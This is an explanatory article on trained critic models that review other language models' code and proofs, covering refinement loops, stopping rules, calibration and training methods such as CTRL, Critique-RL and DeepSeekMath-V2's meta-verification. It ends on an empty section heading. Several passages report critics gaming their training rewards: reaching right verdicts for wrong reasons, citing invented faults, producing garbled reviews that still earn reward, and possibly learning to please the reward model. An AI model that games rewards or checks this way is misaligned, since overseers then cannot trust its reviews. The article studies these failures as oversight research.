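# Trained critic models: how they review another model's work, and whether they can judge when to stop

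## What is a critic model, and what is it used for?

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained to review another model's work. It reads a task and an answer, describes what is wrong with the answer and, in most designs, decides whether the answer is good enough. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator. A critic can start as a copy of the generator and then be trained separately, or it can be a different model.

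Critics exist because language models write code and mathematical arguments faster than people can check them, and much of that work has no automatic test. The generator can use a critic's review to revise its answer, and the two can repeat this as many times as computing resources allow, so they need a rule for when to stop. Because critics sometimes accept wrong answers, the obvious rule of stopping at the first accepted answer can leave errors uncorrected.

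### One round, on one small bug

OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, comes with a convenient example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show it reviewing ChatGPT's solution to a short task: write a Python function that opens the file at a given path, but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. A condensed answer with the same kind of bug looks like this:

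```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The second line works out the file's true location, and the third checks that this location begins with the characters `/safedir`. `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also begins with those characters, so the function opens it even though it is in a different directory.

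The critic receives the task and the code. In a good review, it would point to the `startswith` line, explain that neighbouring directories with similar names pass the check, and recommend `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. CriticGPT's own comment also recommends this function. The generator then receives the task, its first answer and the review, and rewrites the condition, which completes one round. The critic reviews the new version and either accepts it or starts another round. Repeated rounds form a refinement loop, and the rule for ending the loop and returning an answer is called its stopping rule.

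A critic's review can include a critique, a verdict and a score. The critique explains in writing what is wrong and how to fix it, the verdict accepts or rejects the answer, and the score is a number for the answer's quality or the chance that it is right. Few critics produce exactly this set. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for programming problems that writes an analysis, some suggestions and a final "correct" or "incorrect". Their loop stops at the first "correct". *CriticGen* (2026) describes a critic that gives a score, a reason and a suggestion, and then rewrites the answer itself.

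A critic's verdict can be correct even when its critique is wrong. For example, a critic might correctly reject the file function but cite a bug that isn't there. The generator would then use its next attempt to repair the wrong line.

### Four uses

A critic can also be used to choose among answers, which depends only on its score, whereas guiding revision depends mostly on its critique. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N separate answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without revising it. Xie and colleagues also tested their critic on JudgeBench, a benchmark where the task is to pick the better of two answers. The critic picked correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, on answers from a stronger model than the one they had trained it on.

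A critic can also help train the generator. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues note in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) that model judges already supply reward signals for training. Critiques can also be used less directly, to produce training data. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for one particular generator, then trains the generator on the revisions that the critiques improved. The two models then take turns learning. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) uses critics both while a reasoning model is being trained and while it answers.

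The remaining use is helping a human reviewer, which was the purpose of CriticGPT. This use is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. McAleese and colleagues showed the critic's comments to paid code reviewers, who kept some and deleted others. A reviewer can delete a comment about an imaginary bug, which an automatic loop would pass straight to the generator.

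### What a critic is not

A reward model reads the same task and answer as a critic but returns only a number. A score of 0.2 for the file function would give the generator a reason to try again but no hint about where to look. Raw test output is detailed, but the detail is hard to turn into a fix. Xie and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The model solved 7.88% of the problems in a single try, 8.97% after revising from raw test results, and 11.76% when it reasoned in words about the same results before revising.

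An exact checker is a program that decides correctness by rule. A recent example is the checking of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. No referee had to read all 17 million lines, which would have been impossible. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is that statement, and that the proof is valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records the mechanical checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, Lean's core checker replayed every one without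 a rejection, and two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof.

Two of the checkers that the communities used have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. No critic has such a guarantee. The first of the four grounds relied on human judgment, since experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement. For most everyday tasks, nobody has written down in a formal language what the answer must satisfy, so these checkers can't be used. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, come close to an exact checker where they cover the task, but often they don't cover it. For example, the faulty function above would pass both a test that opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and one that tries `/etc/passwd`.

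So a critic's acceptance is weaker evidence than a pass from Lean. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) review code with a general model that works from a prompt and a checklist. They treat a pass from this model as evidence that the code meets its requirements, not as proof.

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of accuracy

If a critic's acceptance is only evidence that an answer is right, we need to measure how strong that evidence is. In an invented example, a generator answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A critic estimates the probability that each answer is right and accepts those it scores at 0.80 or above.

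| Critic's score | Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | accept | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.85 | accept | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 0.75 | reject | 5 | 12 | 29% |
| 0.65 | reject | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| All | | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the critic accepts. Here the critic accepts 12 of the 40 wrong answers, a rate of 30%. A false rejection is a right answer that the critic rejects, and here it rejects 6 of the 60 right answers, or 10%. In a refinement loop, a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer, while a false rejection sends a right answer back for revision, which uses more computation and means the generator may replace it with a wrong one.

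Anyone who wants to stop on acceptance should look at a slightly different number, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Here it is 12 out of 66, or 18%. This share depends on the generator as much as on the critic. Take harder questions, of which the generator gets only 20 in 100 right, and leave the critic's two error rates as they were. It now accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so more than half of what it accepts is wrong. (Assuming that the critic does no worse on harder questions is probably generous.)

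Discrimination is how well a critic tells right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The critic in the table has a fairly good AUROC of 0.86.

The critic is also badly overconfident: its average score is 0.84, but only 60% of the answers are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the critic is right. A critic can be poorly calibrated and still rank answers well. Replacing the four scores in the table with the shares in the last column (0.90, 0.69, 0.29 and 0.06) would make calibration perfect on these answers. The order of the answers wouldn't change, so AUROC would still be 0.86, and a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would make the same picks.

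A stopping rule would behave differently. The rule "accept at 0.80 or above" used to accept 66 answers, 12 of them wrong. With the corrected scores, it accepts only the 40 answers in the top row, 4 of them wrong, but it now rejects 24 right answers. A rule that stops at a stated chance of being right needs scores that match the actual chance, whereas choosing an answer needs only the order of the scores.

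Real measurements show the same split. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that scored their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems. These are not critics' scores, but the same statistics apply. AUROC was 0.72, while average confidence was 79% and accuracy was 52%. Refitting the scores on answers with known outcomes cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.278 to 0.008 and left AUROC unchanged. In two other settings, with a different model, AUROC was 0.54 and 0.44. Rescaling cannot help there because the scores carry almost no information about which answers are right.

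Models that review other models' work also tend to be overconfident. Radharapu and colleagues found that the confidence judges stated was generally too high, and that specially trained judges were about as well calibrated as those without the training, even where their accuracy differed. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, tend to overestimate the chance of success when a weaker model is doing the solving. This is also when a false acceptance is most likely.

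A single summary figure can also mislead in the other direction. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, but a deployed system uses only one. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) compared two scores for the same set of school-level mathematics answers and could not establish a difference in AUROC. Yet when only the most doubtful 5% of answers went to human review, one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other. LeVine and colleagues found something similar with a reviewing model that gives marks from 1 to 10, in a loop that stops at 10. With two small open models, the marks did not help in choosing among five answers, but a 10 was still reliable enough to stop on.

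### From self-review to trained critics

The refinement loop became popular without a trained critic. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

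Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 improving only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains grew to more than 5 points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers, which suggests that the difficulty was in noticing errors rather than repairing them.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested that weak part in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They noticed that some earlier successes had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so they ran the loop with and without correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When correct answers determined when to stop, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without them, it fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score fell much further on a test of common-sense questions, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Using correct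 answers to decide when to stop makes self-review look better than it is, because if the loop never changes a right answer, even random second guesses can raise the score but not lower it.

They also found that part of Self-Refine's success came from unclear initial instructions. One task asked for text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt lacked a clear instruction to include all of them. With that instruction added, a single pass covered 81.8% of the concepts, and repeated self-review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

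Later work has weakened this conclusion but not overturned it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them within the same response. However, correcting a planted error partway through a response is a different task from judging a finished answer. LeVine and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine with seven newer models on tasks that require code to combine several tools. It did worse than a single pass on five of the models but helped considerably on the other two, both open models with low starting scores.

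Huang and colleagues attributed the failure to the models' inability to reliably tell whether their own reasoning was correct. They recommended outside feedback from sources such as unit tests, search engines, and verifiers or critique models trained on good data. Developers have correct solutions and tests for their training problems, though nobody has them for the new problem a user brings, and training a critic can transfer some of that knowledge to new problems. When Qwen2.5-Coder reviewed its own code, Xie and colleagues found that its success rate on CodeContests rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. One review from a version of the same model that they had trained as a critic brought the rate to 11.76%, as high as the untrained model had reached when given the test results.

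## How is a critic trained, and why do judging and advising pull apart?

A common way to train a critic is to have it review an answer, have the generator revise the answer, and reward the critic if the revision is correct. A program checks the revision, and the reward makes similar reviews more likely. Nobody has to grade the review itself, which is much harder to automate than grading an answer.

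A critic that learns only from revisions can get better at advising the generator while its verdicts stay poor. Learning only from verdicts can instead improve the critic's judgment without making its advice useful. Several groups have therefore started to reward judging and advising separately.

### Why reward the revision?

Another method trains the critic on a different model's preferences between pairs of critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compares this method with training on the quality of revisions, and reports why human evaluators preferred one critique to another. Critics trained on a model's preferences often wrote more thorough analyses, but their suggestions tended to be vague, and they occasionally criticised the wrong thing. A thorough analysis can impress a reader, but a revision reward credits it only if the generator can act on it.

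### How CTRL works

Xie and colleagues trained a critic on 18,820 programming problems, each with unit tests, using a method they call CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic and the generator both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained only the critic, so any improvement had to come from it.

The first step is to write example critiques using test results. The generator attempts a problem, a program runs the tests, and a template turns the outcome into a hint. If every test passes, the hint is to give brief praise. If every test fails, the hint is to start again. If only some fail, the hint contains the input, the expected output and the actual output, and, after a crash, the error message. The model then uses the hint to write a critique, with instructions not to mention it or give away a solution. Xie and colleagues discarded critiques that mentioned the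 hint anyway.

In the second step, the critic trains on these critiques with the hints removed. It sees only the problem and the code, and learns to produce the critique the model wrote when it knew the test results. To do this well, it has to infer those results from the code.

The third step is reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes its own critiques and learns from their results. Call the problem x, the first answer y, the critique c and the revised answer y′. Let R(y′) be 1 if the revision passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the critic's parameters, θ, to maximise

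J(θ) = E[R(y′)], where c ∼ Q(c | x, y; θ) and y′ ∼ π(y′ | x, y, c).

Q is the critic and π is the generator. J is the chance that a revision passes, averaged over problems, first answers, the critic's possible critiques and the generator's possible revisions.

This reward is noisy, because a good critique can precede a bad revision and a useless one can precede a lucky revision. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, but the network's predictions were unstable. They switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no such network because it compares critiques of the same answer with each other. The critic writes eight critiques of one answer, and the generator makes one revision from each. The advantage of critique i, meaning how much better it did than the rest of its group, is

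Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose two of the eight revisions pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that answer. Training therefore concentrates on answers where the choice of critique made a difference. Two further terms in the objective limit the size of each update and penalise the critic for drifting far from its starting point.

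In one published example, the generator had to write code that takes a record of which neighbours are equal in a circle of numbers and checks whether the record is consistent. Its code went wrong where the end of the circle meets the beginning. The critic pointed to that spot and recommended union-find, a data structure for tracking which items belong together. A simpler solution exists (the record is inconsistent only if exactly one pair is marked unequal), but the critic gave the generator a workable plan without writing the code for it.

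### What CTRL gained

The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved by a single final answer, for two combinations of generator and benchmark.

| Critic | CodeContests, Qwen2.5-Coder as generator: 1 round | 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o as generator: 1 round | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | | 32.32 | |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36 | 9.21 | 35.36 | 35.54 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 34.82 | 35.18 |
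| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 33.39 | 34.11 |

On CodeContests, five rounds with the trained critic roughly doubled the generator's success rate, while self-critique added little. The trained critic also outperformed GPT-4o as a critic, although GPT-4o is the stronger model overall. CTRL trained only on single rounds, so the continued improvement over five is encouraging. The same generator gained much less on other benchmarks. Five rounds raised its success rate from 30.54% to 33.39% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.83% to 78.68% on the more basic tasks of MBPP+.

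The right half of the table shows that, with GPT-4o as generator on LiveCodeBench, CTRL was better than no critic but worse than the untrained model it had started from. This was mostly because it helped GPT-4o fix fewer wrong solutions. After one round, GPT-4o had gone from wrong to right on 3.93% of all problems with the untrained critic, compared with 2.14% with the trained one.

The gap isn't large. The published percentages are consistent with 112 problems run five times, which would make the difference after one round about two problems. It is still worth taking seriously, because CTRL learned only from Qwen2.5-Coder's revisions, and *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* reports that the value of a critique depends on the model that receives it. In its writing tests, larger generators followed identical critiques more closely and improved more. Advice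 tuned to one generator may therefore suit another less well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same critic raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 25.45% in five rounds.

Slow code may also have contributed. When Qwen2.5-Coder revised its LiveCodeBench solutions with CTRL's advice, 16.61% of them timed out, compared with 10.54% without a critic. CTRL tends to recommend larger rewrites than self-critique does, and some of these seem to produce slower programs.

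### Better verdicts without better advice

CTRL's second and third steps improved different abilities. Xie and colleagues measured judging on CodeContests with macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Supervised training raised the untrained critic's macro F1 from 61.19 to 68.55 but left pass@1 after one revision unchanged at 8.36%. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 to 11.76%, while macro F1 rose only slightly, to 69.10.

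The supervised critic led the generator to repair more wrong answers than the untrained critic did, but also to spoil more right ones. The generator had initially solved 7.88% of the problems, and after this critic's reviews it spoiled its answers to 3.03% of all problems, or nearly two in five of those it had solved. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, the generator spoiled about one in nine of its right answers.

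In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same split in mathematics. They collected about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts, and trained Qwen2.5-14B on them. On problems from AIME 2025, a competition for strong American school students, verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. With a second base model, which already reasoned at length, training again improved the verdicts but lowered accuracy after revision from 52.1% to 51.4%.

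When they read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on shallow or faulty reasoning. Many critiques pointed out an error without explaining how to fix it, or just restated the problem. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks. If the test used an ordinary sample of the model's answers, about 86% of them were wrong, and a critic that rejected every answer would have scored higher.

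### Timid critics and aggressive critics

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a difficulty specific to rewarding revisions, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and school mathematics problems. They trained critics with three rewards, all based on the generator's two attempts. The score r(y) is 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r(y′) scores the revision the same way. The first reward is r(y′), and the second is r(y′) − r(y). The third is 1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, 0.2 if it keeps a right answer right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

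| First answer → revision | Final correctness, r(y′) | Improvement, r(y′) − r(y) | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding final correctness or improvement led the critic to encourage the generator to leave answers alone, which protected right answers but left too many wrong ones in place. The correction reward led the critic to push for changes, so the generator repaired more wrong answers but didn't become much better at keeping right ones. None of the three rewards properly improved the critic's judging, because each made it better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

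For example, suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a third of the first answers are wrong. Suppose also that when the critic advises a change, the generator repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, always advising a change repairs 10 and spoils 20. Under the final-correctness reward, the critic would gain 10 and lose 20, so it does better by never advising a change. The correction reward subtracts only 0.2 for each spoiled answer, or 4 in total, so the critic does better by always advising one.

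Rewarding the critic for improvement gives the same result as rewarding it for final correctness. The two rewards differ only by r(y), the score of the original answer, which is fixed before the critic starts writing, so no critique can change it.

In this example, the timid critic makes the right choice. If it can't tell which answers are wrong, it gets the highest accuracy available by leaving them all alone. Changing the reward for repairs would only move it from one blanket policy to another. To do better than both, it has to get better at judging.

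The reward weights still matter for a model that has to respond to criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained the answering model instead of a critic, and gave it +1 for repairing a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for spoiling a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. Keeping a right answer therefore scores 1.6 points more than spoiling it, compared with 0.2 under the correction reward. On three science benchmarks, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49%. When training rewarded only the final answer, feedback improved accuracy little. However, the feedback came from fixed templates that challenged, questioned or supported the answer without any information about it. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can stand by a good answer, and gives little evidence about how well it uses good advice.

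### Training the judge first

Critique-RL deals with the problem by training in two stages. In Stage I, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the known correctness of the first answer, and 0 otherwise. The revision doesn't count. Stage II adds the revision back and maximises the average of

r(y′) + β₁d − β₂KL,

where d is the Stage I reward for a correct verdict. KL measures how far the critic has drifted from the version that finished Stage I, so the last term discourages it from forgetting how to judge. The β values set the weight of each term. For β₁, the paper gives 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix. The appendix calls the results insensitive to this setting, but it tried only values from 0.88 to 0.92.

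Xi and colleagues tracked judging and advising through training on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the 3B model. Stage I raised verdict accuracy from 66.51% to 78.68%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 44.24% to 45.90%. Stage II raised verdict accuracy to 82.80% and accuracy after revision to 48.60%. The second stage therefore improved final answers more than the first did, even though it improved judging much less, as one would expect if it mostly improved the advice.

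The next table gives results for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell shows accuracy after one revision, with verdict accuracy in brackets. The CTRL row shows results for Xi and colleagues' own version of that method, applied to mathematics.

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 |
| Supervised only | 51.84 (67.59) | 78.77 (79.42) | 59.45 (68.67) |
| CTRL | 53.86 (71.42) | 81.35 (83.44) | 64.96 (71.66) |
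| Critique-RL | 58.40 (85.20) | 87.72 (90.43) | 65.75 (78.09) |

The paper's headline result for this model is an average gain over no critic of 9.02 percentage points on the tasks it trained on and 5.70 on new ones. Its lead over the CTRL version is smaller, at about 3.9 points on the trained tasks and 2.5 on the new ones. The gains on the two new benchmarks were uneven, at 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and only 2.0 on the university-level TheoremQA.

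SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to correct itself, reached 56.52% on MATH. Using a separate critic gave a final accuracy less than two points higher, although the critic's verdicts were right much more often (85.20% against 72.51%). A separate critic can also review other generators' work.

### How much does each part contribute?

Xi and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, again with the 3B model. Complete training gave 48.6% accuracy on MATH. Removing Stage II lowered this to 45.9%, and removing Stage I lowered it to 47.6%. When they kept both stages but dropped the verdict reward and the drift penalty from Stage II, MATH accuracy was 47.3% and verdict accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. All the parts seem to help, though starting with verdicts in Stage I adds only one point.

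The benefit of Stage I may also be hard to distinguish from chance. Replacing the final-correctness reward in Stage II with the improvement reward lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA. The two rewards differ only by something the critic can't affect, so they should give the same training signal on average, and the drop is probably noise. Removing Stage I lowered AQuA accuracy by the same 2.8 points. The evidence for training on verdicts first, as Stage I does, is weaker than the evidence for keeping a verdict reward.

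A further experiment separated advice from judging by giving the system correct verdicts on its first answers. With these verdicts, the system reached 63.1% on MATH with the 7B Critique-RL critic and 57.6% with the CTRL version, so Critique-RL's advice must also be better. But the correct verdicts raised Critique-RL's own result by 4.7 points on MATH and 12.6 on AQuA, which means judging was still limiting the system even after a training stage devoted to it. AQuA is multiple choice, so knowing that an answer is wrong already narrows the options.

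Critique-RL is much more limited on hard problems. In a separate test on AIME 2025 with a different 7B generator, only 6.67% of first answers were right. The supervised critic's verdicts were also right 6.67% of the time, the score a critic would get by accepting every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.10%, but its critic still failed to reject at least two-thirds of the wrong answers, and accuracy after revision rose by less than two points, to 8.50%. A loop that stopped at this critic's first acceptance would usually stop on a wrong answer.

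### Do judging and advising really conflict?

Other evidence suggests that judging and advising conflict less than the supervised results imply. Tang and colleagues followed supervised training with reinforcement learning on two rewards. Their critic earned 1 for a correct verdict. It earned the second reward, the fraction of eight revisions that were correct, only when it had correctly rejected a wrong answer.

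On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning that rewarded only verdicts raised accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and a longer run reached 19.6%. Adding a reward for advice partway through gave 21.2%, and using both rewards from the start gave 19.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came without any reward for advice, even though supervised training on correct verdicts had done almost nothing. This is possibly because the critic began to check more thoroughly, and a critic that finds the error has something useful to tell the generator. Its average output grew from about 500 tokens (pieces of words) to 3,500 over the whole of reinforcement learning. With the stronger base model, adding the advice reward changed accuracy little, raising it by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowering it by 0.7 on AIME 2024.

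In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on building interactive web pages. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, acted as generator, critic and reviser, and learned all three roles together. Automated browser tests checked which requirements each page met. The critic received only the requirements and the code. It earned one reward for identifying which requirements the page failed and another for how much the revisions improved the page.

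| Critic's reward | WebRise score | WebGen-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Advice only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Judging first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Training the critic first to judge, then to both judge and advise, worked best on each benchmark, as in the two mathematics studies. The other results depended on the task. Judging alone beat advice alone on WebRise but did worse on WebGen-Bench. A version that learned to revise without any critique scored 40.0 on WebRise, 1.5 points below the full method, but just 26.7 on WebGen-Bench.

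Meng and colleagues also adapted Critique-RL to these tasks, with mixed results. It scored 33.8 on WebRise, compared with 32.8 for the same loop without training, but 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 31.1 for the untrained loop. Researchers testing a competitor's method may not get the best results from it, but these results are a reason not to assume that Critique-RL's gains in mathematics will carry over to other work.

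### What the reward can't see

The revision reward is still a rough measure of a critique. CTRL makes one revision per critique, so a critique that leads to success 30% of the time will sometimes earn 1 and more often 0. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) instead samples several revisions from the same critique and bases the reward on how many are right. This improved both answering and critiquing with Qwen2.5-7B. For the critique with a 30% success rate, averaging over eight revisions would cut the standard deviation of the reward from 0.46 to 0.16, but would require generating and checking eight times as many revisions.

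A second problem, which averaging doesn't remove, is that the generator may succeed without the critique's help. A vague comment such as "check your calculation" gives it another attempt, which may be enough on an easy problem. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revision is right and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. Comparing critiques of the same answer, as GRPO does, also helps, because a vague critique gets no advantage unless it does better than the others.

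Many critiques that lead to successful repairs seem to be good. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 600 such critiques from Critique-RL, with the correct solutions available, and it rated 93.3% as high quality. The sample excluded critiques that didn't lead to a repair, so it can't show how often the critic gives bad advice overall.

CTRL and Critique-RL both need a way to check final answers during training. CTRL uses unit tests and Critique-RL uses known answers to mathematics problems, but many tasks have neither. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model. The average score rose from 19.94 with an untrained critic to 20.81 with a trained one. However, the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the critic may have learned to raise that model's scores without making the summaries better.

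Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't show that the faults a critic describes are real. Checking those faults requires something more, such as a reference solution to compare them with or a second model to review the critique.

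## How can a critic be taught to find real faults and not invent them?

If training rewards a critic only for giving the right score, a critic that blames the wrong step can earn as much reward as one that finds the real error. The critic can then learn to earn high rewards while inventing faults.

Researchers have tried two main remedies. One uses a second model to check whether the faults in each review are real. The other trains the critic to imitate a copy of itself that is given the correct solution. Both can improve critiques, though one study found that the second model helped little.

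Critics often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick the better of two answers and found that about 20–30% of the correct picks came with a flawed critique. They blame the small number of possible verdicts, because a model guessing between two answers is right half the time. In mathematics, by contrast, bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer.

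Training a critic on verdicts alone can make it more likely to reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B this way in *R-Align*. Its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they instead rewarded a correct verdict only if its reasons matched a reference explanation, that share fell to 29.2% and accuracy reached 76.3%.

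*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder failure in training critics for proofs. Some reviews were full of loops and repeated phrases but happened to end in the right verdict. These reviews earned the reward, so they became more common, and the critic often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. Yang and colleagues added a model that cancels the reward for garbled reviews, but it checks only how a review is written, so a fluent review of an imaginary error still passes.

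### A second model to check the faults

The best-known attempt to check the faults themselves is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with fatal errors or serious gaps.

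The critic sees the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis and gives one of the three scores. Its first training reward was

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the critic's. R_format is 1 if the review follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Neither factor depends on which faults the critic names.

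Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, which is a review of the review. Mathematicians graded the critic's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the cited faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. Training of the critic then continued with the reward

R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the factors multiply, a review with the right score but only invented faults now earns nothing.

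This method depends on it being easier to check a named fault than to search a whole proof for one. Shao and colleagues report that it is, and that models need less training data to learn it. They also trained the critic on the meta-verification data, so the final model can both find faults and check whether named faults are real.

### What the combined reward encourages

Under its instructions, the meta-verifier grades only the faults that a review cites. If a review cites none, the meta-verifier must accept the review's analysis of errors as reasonable, even when the proof is obviously wrong, so only R_score penalises missed errors.

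The next table shows the consequences for a proof with minor errors that a mathematician scored 0.5. It assumes that the layout is correct and that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critic's review | Critic's score | R_score | R_meta | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites only real errors | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites one real and one invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cites only invented errors | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
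| Finds no errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, inventing an error earned 1 and finding none earned 0.5. The combined reward reverses that order, as Shao and colleagues intended. But a critic that can't find the minor error now does best by reporting that there is none. The new factor therefore discourages false alarms more than it encourages a longer search. (If the proof had a fatal error, finding nothing would earn 0.)

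The results fit this interpretation. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier supplied both these quality grades and the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*, using proofs from university mathematics. They trained one critic only on its verdicts and another on both its verdicts and its reasons. The second critic rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, the first rejected 67.3%, and both accepted valid ones at about the same rate. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each review with an expert's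 written analysis of the same proof.

Multiplying the rewards may not be the best way to combine them. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to check whether an image matches its description and to draw a box around any faulty region. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for the box barely improved the verdicts, and training the two skills as separate tasks worked better. When the rewards are multiplied, the critic gets no credit for locating a fault unless its verdict is also right, so a weak critic rarely learns anything about location. DeepSeek multiplies its rewards in the same way, though the results may be different for proofs.

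### Teaching the generator to review itself

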